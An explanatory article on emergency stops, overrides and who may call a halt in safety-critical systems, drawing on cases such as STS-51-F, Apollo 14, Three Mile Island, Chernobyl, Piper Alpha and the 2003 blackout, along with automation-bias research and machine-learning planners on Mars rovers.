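A spacecraft as a whole resembles the machines that ISO 13850 exempts, because cutting all its power would usually make things worse. But engineers can apply most of the factory rules to its thrusters, robot arms and instruments while keeping the radio, heaters and main power supply running.

| Feature of a factory stop | Use on a spacecraft |
|---|---|
| Separate from the control software | Carries over, for instance as radio commands that reach the hardware without the main computer |
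| Stops when power is lost | Suits a thruster valve that a spring closes, but not the whole vehicle or an engine during an essential burn |
| Overrides every other function | Carries over, except during critical sequences such as entering orbit |
| Stays in force until reset | Carries over to thrusters and stored commands, provided the ground can still send the reset |
| Reset does not restart the machine | Carries over, as in the ECSS rule that a schedule stays disabled after the software starts |
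| Feedback that the stop worked | Carries over, but a distant spacecraft's reply arrives late |
| Silence causes a stop | Suits a watchdog on a thruster, while long silence from the ground should start a search for contact |

The stop categories mean something different in orbit, because a spacecraft keeps turning after its thrusters stop, as the space station probably did after Nauka's misfire. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would be to cancel the rotation with healthy thrusters and then shut them off. Safe mode is closer to category 2, because the spacecraft suspends its work but uses power to stay pointed correctly. If a thruster is stuck on, however, cutting its power at once is the right response, even though controllers then have to deal with the rotation.

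Testing is harder as well. Controllers may be unable to test a thruster cutoff in flight without firing the thruster, and nobody can replace a welded contact. If engineers test the single channel from the earlier example before launch and never again, its average chance of failure over a ten-year mission is about 0.04, ten times that of the factory stop, which is tested yearly. A rocket's flight termination system needs to work for only a few minutes, soon after its last test. With the same failure rate, a single channel would stay above 99.9% reliability for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, after a perfect test, which leaves room for some launch delays.

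A latched stop can keep a factory motor switched off until someone resets it, but if it switched off a spacecraft's command receiver, controllers would have no way to send the reset. Designers therefore normally keep the receiver powered or have a separate timer switch it back on.

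## When stopping is the wrong action

A stop that works every time can still do harm if someone uses it at the wrong moment. It may shut down a healthy engine that a crew needs, or turn off the cooling of an overheating reactor. Designers therefore limit the power to stop, but any limit that prevents a needless stop can also delay or block a necessary one.

### How sure a person has to be

Suppose an alarm suggests that a machine has a fault, and the operator must either stop it or let it run. Stopping costs *S*, whether or not the fault is real. Continuing costs nothing if the alarm is false and *H* if the fault is real. If the probability of a real fault is *p*, continuing costs *pH* on average, so stopping is the better choice when

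*p* > *S*/*H*

If *H* is fifty times *S*, the threshold is 2%. An operator who thinks there is a 3% chance of a real fault should stop, even though 97 out of 100 such stops will be unnecessary.

This assumes that the stop is safe and always prevents the harm. If it prevents the harm only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%. If the stop endangers a crew, the threshold can rise much further. Suppose an abort has a one in ten chance of causing a loss as bad as *H*. Stopping then costs *S* + 0.1*H* on average, and the threshold becomes

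(*S* + 0.1*H*)/*H* = 2% + 10% = 12%

The same alarm can therefore justify stopping on the launch pad but not in flight. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of real faults but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. A million flights would produce 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so any one alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. The team should stop on the launch pad, where the threshold for stopping is 2%, but the crew should continue and look for more evidence in flight, where the threshold is 12%.

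The calculation is more useful to engineers who decide in advance when an automatic shutdown should be active than to control room operators, who neither know the numbers exactly nor have time to work them out.

### A Shuttle engine shut down by its sensors

Flight controllers switched the Space Shuttle's automatic engine shutdown on and off during a single climb, when Challenger launched on mission STS-51-F on 29 July 1985. Each of the three main engines had a computer that shut the engine down if a fuel pump overheated, because the engine could otherwise explode. Two sensors on each engine measured the pump's temperature with thin platinum wires. The wires' electrical resistance rose with temperature, and a failing wire could look like an overheating pump. The computer ignored implausibly high readings but treated a reading just above the shutdown limit as real.

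According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), one of two temperature sensors on a pump in the centre engine failed 3 minutes 41 seconds after liftoff. The other was already drifting upward, and when its reading crossed the limit at 5 minutes 43 seconds, the computer shut the engine down. The pump was probably healthy. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) explains that if the pump had been running hot, engineers would have expected a valve that fed it to move and the engine's pressures to change, but neither happened.

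Challenger could still reach a low orbit on two engines. The danger of losing another engine changed from minute to minute, and so did the automatic shutdown setting.

| Time after liftoff | Automatic shutdown of the other two engines | If a second engine stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min 43 s | Software inhibits it | The crew might not reach a runway |
| About 7 min | The crew enables it, on Houston's instruction | The crew could land in Europe |
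| About 8 min 10 s | Still enabled | Challenger could no longer land in Europe and drop its fuel tank safely, so it had to reach orbit |
| 8 min 13 s | Houston has the crew inhibit it again | Challenger could not reach orbit |

At 8 minutes 13 seconds, a sensor on a second engine crossed the limit. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, called "limits to inhibit", and the crew switched off the automatic shutdown. If the second pump had really been overheating, the engine might have exploded. But a false shutdown at that point would have been nearly as bad, so *S* was close to *H* and the threshold was close to 100%. Howard could also watch the engine's other readings.

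Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, and the crew completed the mission. It's less certain that Howard's call saved them. The other sensor on that engine stayed within its limits, according to the mission report. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, told NASA's newsletter that it was very difficult to know whether the engine would have shut down without the call.

Engineers already knew these sensors were unreliable. Rocketdyne, which made the engines, had developed a better way to bond the parts by spring 1984, but testing took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*. The new sensors first flew on the next mission.

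### An abort button that nobody had pressed

In February 1971, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were orbiting the Moon in Apollo 14's lander. About three hours before their descent, controllers in Houston saw that the lander's computer was receiving an abort command. In the transcript by Woods, Feist and colleagues, Houston tells Mitchell that the abort bit "looks set" and reads him the steps to clear it.

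The signal appeared four times, and tapping the panel could make it disappear. In its report on the mission, NASA concluded that a loose bit of metal inside the sealed switch had probably bridged the contacts. The computer would have ignored the signal in orbit, but the same signal during the descent would have caused it to abort the landing.

The computer looked for an abort signal four times a second and obeyed it only if a flag in its memory allowed aborts. Don Eyles, a programmer at MIT, first thought of clearing this flag. However, the software set it again 0.2 seconds after the engine started, so a false signal could still have triggered an abort before the crew cleared it a second time. Fjeld (2009), in *Masking the Abort Discrete*, describes the solution that the programmers found:

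1. Before ignition, Mitchell entered the number of an abort program in the part of the memory that recorded which program was running. The computer would not start an abort if one already appeared to be in progress.
2. The false number also prevented the computer from raising the engine to full thrust after 26 seconds, so Shepard did this by hand.
3. Mitchell turned on automatic steering, cleared the flag that allowed aborts and restored the correct program number.
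4. Shepard moved his throttle to minimum, which gave the computer control of the engine again.

Engineers wrote and checked the procedure within two hours, and the landing went ahead. However, the procedure would have made an abort slower. If the crew had needed one, Mitchell would first have had to press about 17 keys in sequence to make the computer accept it, which takes more than eight seconds at two keys a second.

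For later missions, NASA changed the software so that a crew could lock out the abort buttons. A crew that did so would have to use a separate backup guidance system for any abort. That system could also fail, as it did on Apollo 14 while the lander was returning from the surface to the command module.

### Emergency cooling cut back at Three Mile Island

Unlike Shepard and Mitchell, who overrode a false signal, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode a correct one on 28 March 1979. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling circuit had stuck open, and the reactor was losing its cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close.

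About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 3,800 litres of water a minute. Two and a half minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than a tenth of that amount. They were watching the water level in the *pressurizer*, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to keep the circuit's pressure steady. They had learned in training not to let this tank fill completely, because the pressure could then change sharply. The level was rising only because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor.

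In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit had dropped, which pointed to a leak. Nobody shut off the leak until more than two hours after the accident began, and about half the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

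The threshold calculation also applies to turning off a protective system. Suppose that leaving the pumps on needlessly does harm *S* and turning them off when the reactor needs them does harm *H*. If *H* is again fifty times *S*, the operators should turn the pumps off only if they are more than 98% sure that the reactor doesn't need them. A rising water level alone could not justify that confidence.

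Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, without damaging the reactor. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, recommended clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island did not receive them before its accident. Afterward, regulators told operators of similar plants to leave the pumps on for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was at least 28°C below its boiling point, unless other emergency pumps had taken over.

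### A shutdown that added reactivity at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union pressed the shutdown button during a test, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The button should have lowered the reactor's *reactivity*, which determines whether its chain reaction grows or dies away, but because of the control rods' design, it probably raised the reactivity first.

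Control rods absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. Each of these rods had graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so reactivity rose there until the absorbing part arrived.

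The rods took 18 seconds to travel the full distance of about 7 metres. At a steady speed, the graphite would push out 1.25 metres of water in about three seconds. In Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, the operator pressed the button at 1:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on at 1:23:43.

The shutdown was dangerous only in certain conditions. Rods that were already partly inserted could start to absorb neutrons as soon as they moved, but the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods completely. The reactor was also running at low power, in a state where extra steam in the cooling water increased its power.

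*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes that the control rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor" but that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. Coolant pumps slowing down or a fuel channel bursting could also have triggered one.

In its first report, in 1986, the group claimed that an automatic shutdown, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. It withdrew this claim in 1992. The automatic shutdown would have moved the same rods and might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. Choosing between a human and an automatic halt makes little difference if both depend on the same faulty equipment.

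Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but didn't make them, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The operators therefore had no reason to think that pressing the button could be as harmful as the fault it was meant to stop.

### Covers and second steps

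A cover over the button or switch is the simplest protection against a needless stop. A two-step control adds a separate action, such as arming a system before firing it. The engine on Apollo's lander needed both an arming command and a start command, so a loose piece of metal in the start switch could not fire it.

Both methods delay the command. If lifting a cover takes half a second, the robot arm in the earlier example, moving at 2 metres per second, travels another metre. That delay is hard to justify for an emergency stop in a factory, where a needless stop usually does little harm. It makes more sense for a command that destroys a rocket. A second step also adds a part that can fail, and it gives little protection if operators complete the first step in advance to save time.

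### Voting among sensors and contacts

After Apollo 14, NASA also rewired the lander's engine stop switches. Each had two sets of contacts in parallel, so either set could stop the engine. The new wiring put them in series, so both sets had to close to stop it. For the engine start switch, NASA used a combination of four contacts, because rust had kept a similar switch from closing in a ground test.

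The table shows the trade-off for a stop switch, assuming that its contacts fail independently and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing when it shouldn't and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to close when it should.

| Contacts | Chance of a false stop | Chance that a needed stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two, either can stop the engine | 0.002 | 0.000001 |
| Two, both must close | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
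| Four, in two pairs, where both contacts in either pair must close | 0.000002 | 0.000004 |

Four contacts protect against both kinds of mistake, at the price of more wiring and more parts to test.

Engineers can apply the same voting to sensors. In the earlier alarm example, a second independent and equally reliable sensor would raise the chance of a real fault from 9% to about 91% if it also raised the alarm, and lower it to 0.1% if it did not. But both sensors on Challenger's centre engine had the same weakness and failed on the same flight, so their agreement was much weaker evidence. The pump's pressure and valve position were better evidence because they didn't depend on the sensors' wires.

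### Bypasses and the battleshort

A *bypass* temporarily disables a protective function, usually for a test, a repair or an unusual phase of operation. At Chernobyl, operators could bypass some automatic shutdowns by connecting wires between exposed terminals. They also ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked. The chief engineer had authorised this for the test. The IAEA's group did not think it affected the accident, but criticised the plant for running so long without a vital safety system. After the accident, new rules prohibited bypassing the emergency shutdown while the reactor was producing power, and engineers introduced a two-key system for bypasses.

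A time limit makes a forgotten bypass less dangerous. If a plant needs a protection once a year on average, at a random time, an 11-hour bypass has about a 0.13% chance of covering that moment, and a 30-minute bypass has about a 0.006% chance. The real risk is often higher, because people tend to use bypasses during tests and repairs, when faults are more likely.

If a bypass has a time limit, the protection may return halfway through a repair and shut down a healthy machine. A warning a few minutes beforehand gives workers a chance to extend the bypass, although they may come to do so by habit. Linking the bypass to the machine's condition can work better. On Challenger, the automatic shutdown came back on when the crew could safely lose another engine, a moment no one could have set a fixed timer for in advance.

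Military equipment sometimes has a *battleshort*, a switch that disables many of its protective shutdowns during combat. A generator might normally stop when its oil pressure falls, to save the engine. But if it powers a ship's radar during a missile attack, stopping it could lead to the loss of the ship, so the crew may prefer to let it run until it breaks. *S* is then larger than *H*, so stopping is wrong even if the fault is certain.

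A battleshort may ruin the equipment or start a fire, and it becomes a serious hazard if someone leaves it on after the fighting ends. Designers usually put a guard on the switch and a warning light beside it. They may also keep a few shutdowns active, such as one that stops an engine if it spins too fast.

### The nuclear rule on finishing what has started

IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires that operators be able to start the automatic protective actions by hand from the control room, using as few steps and relying on as little equipment as possible. But once a protective action has started, whether automatically or by hand, it must run to completion. US regulations make the 1991 edition of the standard binding on newer plants.

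The rule prevents a protective system from stopping halfway because conditions briefly improve. Suppose low pressure triggers emergency cooling, and the valves take 15 seconds to open. After five seconds, the first water might raise the pressure above the trigger level. Without the rule, the valves might stop a third of the way open, or the system might keep switching on and off.

IEEE 603 also requires a deliberate action by an operator to return the system to normal, like the reset of a latched stop. But it allows operators to intervene before that, because a valve may break or a pump may flood something important. IEEE 603 alone would therefore not have kept the emergency pumps running at Three Mile Island. An older standard, IEEE 279, already had a similar rule at the time of the accident. Once the pumps were running and the valves were open, the system had completed its action, and the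 operators were free to reduce the flow. The later instructions on water temperature specified when they could do so.

IEEE 603 requires the control room to show which protections are bypassed. If plant conditions change so that a bypass is no longer permitted, the system must automatically remove the bypass, restore the permitted conditions or start the protective action.

### Whether people or automation should prevail

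Automatic protection acts quickly and isn't affected by fear or schedule pressure. Engineers can also examine its rules for months before anyone depends on them. Three Mile Island is strong evidence for letting it prevail, because the automatic response was right and operators who misunderstood the situation undid it. Autonomous flight termination goes further and gives people no veto.

Automation depends on its sensors and on what its designers expected. Faulty sensors caused computers to shut down one of Challenger's engines and MCAS to push down the noses of healthy aircraft. People may have information that the software lacks, such as that a switch is broken or that going up is the only safe option left. NASA's crew override rule rests partly on this argument.

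These cases can't show how often operators or automatic systems are right, because investigators write long reports about disasters and narrow escapes, while an automatic shutdown that works as planned may get only a line in a logbook. They are more useful for comparing good and bad overrides. Howard had evidence that didn't come from the suspect sensors, and her team had practised a very similar engine failure three days before launch. The operators at Three Mile Island had far more time than she did, but they relied on one misleading indicator and gave too little weight to the falling pressure.

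Overriding a protective system should therefore require independent evidence that the system is wrong, unless stopping would be disastrous even if the alarm were true. Designers can help by displaying the other relevant measurements beside the control that turns off the protection. They also need to decide, for each function, whether the operator or the automation prevails when they disagree. It makes sense to let either one start a reactor shutdown and to make the shutdown hard to cancel. For an engine shutdown during a rocket's ascent, the right choice may change several times in three minutes.

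## Who may call a halt, and why people hesitate

A stop button only helps if someone feels entitled to press it, so organisations have to decide in advance who may call a halt, what evidence justifies one, and who decides when to continue.

### Decisions made before the flight

NASA's *flight rules* are written decisions about what a team will do if a particular problem occurs. They cover the whole mission, much as launch commit criteria cover the countdown. Each rule states a condition and a response, usually with the reasoning behind it, so controllers can tell whether the rule fits their situation.

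For the valve due to open at 12:00, a set of rules might read like this:

- If the tank pressure is above 8 bar for more than 5 seconds before 11:59:50, inhibit the valve and the pump.
- If this happens after 11:59:50, when nobody can recall the valve command, start the abort sequence.
- If the two pressure sensors disagree, treat the higher reading as correct.
- Anyone on shift may call the halt. Only the shift supervisor may end it.

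The operator who sees a bad reading at 11:59:30 no longer has to work out what it means for the plant or whether she has the authority to act. This shortens her decision time, which was 10 of the 26 seconds in the original example.

Rules written without testing may not suit the machine. About a year before Starliner's first flight, its operations team ran simulations with the full flight control team and a draft of the sequencers' instructions. According to Dempsey and colleagues, this let the team try out early versions of the flight rules and procedures while both could still change.

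No set of rules covers everything, so NASA authorizes one person in mission control, the *flight director*, to take any action needed for the safety of the crew and the mission, including departing from the rules. Controllers at the other consoles each watch one system and make recommendations. They put crew safety first, then the vehicle, then mission success. If there is no time to consult the ground, the commander on board acts.

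Many more people can stop a launch countdown. During Shuttle countdowns, anyone in the control room could declare a no-go, but the launch director decided whether to resume. This split makes sense because only one engineer may be able to see a fault, while resuming safely requires knowing the state of every system. In flight, where a needless halt can do more harm, NASA leaves more of the decision to the flight director and the commander.

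### Blurred roles at Wallops

In 2018, NASA human factors specialists assessed how staff handled these roles in the range safety room at NASA's launch site in Virginia (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019, *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility*). They observed two launches and several days of simulations, interviewed staff and visited three military ranges for comparison.

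Four people sat at the safety console. The surveillance officer looked for ships and aircraft in the danger area, and the system safety officer monitored the flight termination system. The flight safety officer followed the rocket and decided whether to destroy it. The range safety officer led the team and gave the final safety "go" to the test director. To stop a launch in the terminal count, the range safety officer had to turn a signal light red, activate the abort and announce "Abort, Abort, Abort".

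During simulations, however, duties such as calling out the rocket's condition moved between the range safety officer and the flight safety officer, depending on who was in each seat. The training material assigned some of these duties differently than the team did, and the range had no overall operating procedure to settle the matter. Staff also used "copy", "roger" and "yeah" interchangeably on the radio network.

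Less than 15 minutes before the launch of a small research rocket, an 80-foot boat entered the danger area. The surveillance officer calculated the risk by hand to decide whether the launch could go ahead, while several colleagues crowded around him, looking at his screens, asking questions and trying to help. He did not report feeling more stressed, but the assessors thought the crowding could have affected his accuracy or delayed his decision. The range later added software to do the calculation.

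The seating plan caused another difficulty. Managers had put the range safety officer and the flight safety officer at opposite ends of the console so that they would have to talk over the recorded network, but during the same launch the assessors saw safety staff leave their seats and talk off the network. The operators wanted the two officers to sit close enough to see each other's displays and check each other's decisions.

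Null and colleagues recommended regular training, a standard procedure and physical limits on who could enter the room. Vandenberg, a military range in California, already treated its safety room as a quiet zone and used bookcases to keep observers away from the operators. At Cape Canaveral, officers trained monthly with scripted phrases and said this reduced chatter. The assessors did not count errors or compare ranges statistically, so they identified plausible risks but could not estimate how often blurred roles lead to a wrong decision. The risks were likely to grow, because the range expected to increase from about five launches a year to nearly 20 by 2020 and had removed one safety position since 2016.

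### Platforms that kept pumping into a fire

On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to two other production platforms, Tartan and Claymore, and to a gas-pumping platform called MCP-01. The disaster killed 167 men, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

Piper's production stopped, but Tartan and Claymore kept producing oil. They shared an export route with Piper, so the pressure they maintained could push oil back toward the leak and feed the fire. Over about the next 80 minutes, the heat burst the gas pipelines one after another. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* puts the flames at about 200 metres high, releasing energy at about three times the United Kingdom's rate of energy consumption.

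Each platform had a manager who could shut it down. Accounts emphasise different reasons why the managers waited. A teaching case, Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, attributes the delay to company pressure to maintain production. The engineering blog moonmetrix points out that the first explosions cut communications with Piper, which delayed the shutdowns on Claymore and Tartan.

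Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the managers were poorly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform. Claymore's manager had formal authority to stop oil production, but he behaved as if he needed someone else's consent. He tried to find out more and consulted the company on shore, while his operations superintendent urged him to shut down. Cullen thought he had been reluctant to take responsibility for doing so.

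The loss of communications should have made the decision easier, because a manager who can see a neighbouring platform on fire and can't reach anyone on it has good reason to stop sending oil toward it. A rule written beforehand could have required managers to shut down if Piper reported a major fire, or if it was visibly on fire and didn't answer.

A prompt shutdown would probably not have saved the platform. Moonmetrix argues that the neighbours could not have emptied the gas pipelines quickly enough, because the lines held large amounts of pressurised gas even with the supply turned off. Stopping the oil might have weakened the early fire and gained some time, but it's uncertain how many lives that would have saved.

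The platforms' dependence on each other also made any stop expensive. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that Piper had two pumps for returning liquid separated from the gas to the oil export line, and that without them all three platforms would have had to shut down. One pump was down for maintenance that day, with its relief valve removed. When the other failed that night, the crew tried to restart the first, and the leak that caused the explosion probably came from where the valve had been.

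On Piper itself, Cullen found no systematic attempt to lead the men to escape, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Many waited in the living quarters for instructions that never came. Cullen recommended that companies consider ability to command when choosing managers, and give them practice in making emergency decisions.

### An hour to disconnect part of Cleveland

Electricity grid operators can stop a failure from spreading by *load shedding*, or disconnecting some customers to relieve the lines that supply the rest. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio didn't shed load, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

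At 3:05 p.m., a high-voltage line in northern Ohio touched a tree and disconnected. Two more lines failed in the next 40 minutes, and their power moved to the remaining lines. At 4:05:57, the overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnected too. Protective relays, which can disconnect a line in less than a tenth of a second, then responded to the overloads as if they were short circuits and spread the failure from line to line. Within about seven minutes, the blackout had reached much of the northeastern United States and Ontario.

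The operators' last chance to stop the cascade was before the Sammis-Star line failed. The joint US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the cascade. That is about 2.4% of the roughly 61,800 megawatts that the blackout cut off.

The task force concluded that the utility, FirstEnergy, "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. FirstEnergy's control room alarms stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. Judging by the logs, one operator knew about this at 2:14 but a colleague at another desk learned of it only at 3:45, although staff may have written those entries later. The operators could have analyzed what would happen if another line failed, but apparently didn't.

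Hesitation is therefore only part of the explanation. Claymore's manager could see a fire and was slow to use his authority, whereas FirstEnergy's operators mostly didn't know they needed to use theirs. Even someone who understood the danger would have faced an unpleasant choice, because disconnecting 1,500 megawatts would have cut power to a large part of a city and, if it worked, nobody would have seen the blackout it prevented.

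### What grid operators must be able to do now

The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to replace voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules. The rules took effect in the United States in 2007, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces them under government supervision.

NERC's standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to act to keep their part of the grid reliable, either directly or by instructing others. A company that receives such an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. Under EOP-011, operators' emergency plans must provide for manual load shedding that they can carry out in time to deal with the emergency.

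The last requirement depends on equipment and preparation as much as authority. A plan to phone 40 substations wouldn't meet it if the lines will overload in ten minutes. After the blackout, FirstEnergy had to develop the ability to disconnect 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order.

### Why one person's threshold is higher

A person who stops a healthy system can expect questions about the cost. If several people see a warning and nobody acts, they share the blame, and there may be none if the warning was false. This can make a careful employee wait much longer than the organisation wants.

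Suppose an operator expects blame *B* for a needless halt and blame *D* for failing to call a necessary one. If *p* is the probability of a real fault, a person who considers only blame will call the halt when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B*/(*B* + *D*)

If both kinds of blame are equal, the operator waits until a fault is more likely than not. If the blame for inaction is spread over a group, so that *D* is only a quarter of *B*, the threshold rises to 80%. An organisation using blame alone would have to cut *B* to 1/49 of *D* to lower the threshold to the 2% in the earlier alarm example.

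People also care about safety for its own sake, so real thresholds are probably lower than these. But the formula shows why telling staff to "speak up" achieves little if managers question them harshly after each false alarm.

US rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Whoever receives the order must comply immediately, and the person in charge must make sure the work stops safely. Only a designated person with final authority over the facility may allow the work to resume, and the company must record that decision in writing. Launch countdowns similarly let many people stop the clock but allow only a few to restart it.

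The blackout task force recommended similar protection from lawsuits and retaliation for grid operators who shed load under approved guidelines. It also asked regulators to state publicly that shedding load this way was not a sign of failure. The protection depended on following approved guidelines, which is another reason to write the rules beforehand. An operator can then defend a halt by showing that the readings met the written condition, even if there turned out to be no fault.

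### Whether people notice failing automation

None of these protections helps if the person doesn't notice a problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students steered, followed a route and watched a set of gauges. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

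The students' screens showed all the information they needed. The aid failed to report six events that appeared on the gauges. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, compared with 59% for students who had it. In six other cases, the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time.

These were students in a basic simulator, but experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that no alert announced. When a false message reported an engine fire, nearly all of them trusted it and shut the engine down, although other indications showed it was healthy. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

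An earlier experiment helps explain why people miss failures in reliable automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 volunteers steer, manage fuel and supervise an automatic engine monitor. The volunteers caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the monitor caught nearly all of its failures. A controller with three other tasks and a system that hasn't failed in months is much more likely to miss a failure than these volunteers were.

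Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in doctors using a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from the chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and involved written cases, not moving machinery, but it suggests that a general course on AI does not protect people from being misled by specific errors.

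*Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published since 2015. It finds that having a system explain itself doesn't reliably reduce misplaced trust, because a complicated or misleading explanation can increase it, especially among less experienced users. For someone deciding whether to halt a sequence, an independent measurement is probably more useful than a longer explanation from the suspect software.

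### A second person and a dedicated watcher

Adding another person is a common remedy. NASA first planned to have one pilot handle all the crew's actions on its commercial capsules, with the other astronauts as passengers. It later decided to train a copilot as well, based on lessons from teamwork training in aviation and spaceflight.

A second person is less useful if both people watch the same display and trust the same alert. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong advice as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events. This may be because it is easier to remind people to question an instruction than to look for an event that no one has mentioned.

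On Starliner, the flight activities officer, the controller who specialised in the automation, was responsible for that search. If a pump failed, for example, the sequencer might hours later wait for a signal that the pump could no longer send. The officer could warn the specialists while they still had time to choose a response.

This job requires working out what the automation will do next and comparing that with the spacecraft's actual condition, which is different from watching for alarms. The other controllers still needed to know how the sequences affected their own systems. No controlled study has compared control rooms with and without the position, so the case for it rests on the needs the team discovered in simulations.

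### Rehearsing the halt

With practice, people are more likely to use a halt, and the halt is more likely to work. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 participants managed a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced a few wrong diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly than those who had only heard that errors were possible, though some still didn't check enough.

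A rehearsal should include automation that fails without warning and some false alarms. It should also continue until someone has halted the system, made it safe and decided whether to resume. A team that always ends the exercise when somebody says "abort" doesn't learn whether the right person heard it or what the sequencer did next. Starliner's controllers looked for weaknesses in the automation during training and reported them to the engineers, who decided whether to change the design.

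This takes time and people. Dempsey and colleagues write that when Boeing's programme allocated staff and money, it had not anticipated how much of this work the operations team would do, so training and software changes had to compete with other tasks. At Wallops, the team trained on the same equipment it used for launches, so more launches would leave less time for practice. Vandenberg's staff already struggled to fit in enough training with 10 to 15 launches a year.

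## Stopping planners and controllers that use machine learning

People can halt part of a stored schedule because they can read it. The operator in the earlier example sees at 11:50 that the valve will open at 12:00, and she inhibits that command. She may have nothing comparable to inspect in a system that uses machine learning. Engineers train such a system on examples or in a simulator, which sets thousands to billions of internal numbers. The system calculates its actions from those numbers and the latest data.

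How much this matters depends on what the system produces. A learned *planner* proposes a route or a list of commands, which people can read before any of it runs, even if they can't tell why the planner produced it. A learned *controller* turns sensor readings directly into actions, perhaps ten times a second. If a learned controller were running the tank, nobody could look up what the valve would do at 12:00, because that would depend on the readings at 12:00. The operator could still inhibit the valve, but the controller would keep adjusting everything else and might speed up the pump because the flow was too low. Engineers would have to test the controller with the valve blocked to learn beforehand how it would respond.

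### Goals in place of commands

NASA's Perseverance rover has had an onboard planner on Mars since late 2023, and the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). But when onboard software decides what to do and when, ground controllers no longer have a complete timetable.

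Castano and colleagues worked out how a team might operate such a spacecraft. Scientists would send it a ranked list of goals, possibly more than it had time or power for, and the planner would probably skip the least important. Before sending the goals, the team would simulate many possible outcomes, look closely at those that came near a limit, and adjust the goals until the results were acceptable. Afterwards, the team would reconstruct what the software had decided and why. This reconstruction matters for safety because a planner can hide a fault by working around it. If a battery weakened, for example, the planner might schedule fewer observations, and operators on the ground might not notice anything wrong.

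An operator would block an action on such a spacecraft by removing a goal or adding a constraint, such as a ban on using one camera. Engineers can program a conventional planner to reject every plan that breaks a constraint. Training a learned planner to respect the constraint only makes violations less likely, so separate software has to check its plans.

### Drives planned by a model on Earth

In December 2025, Perseverance completed two drives along routes that a generative AI model had planned on Earth. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, used the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic. NASA describes the process:

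1. The model analysed images from a camera orbiting Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
2. It generated a continuous path with *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners usually place these no more than 100 metres apart.
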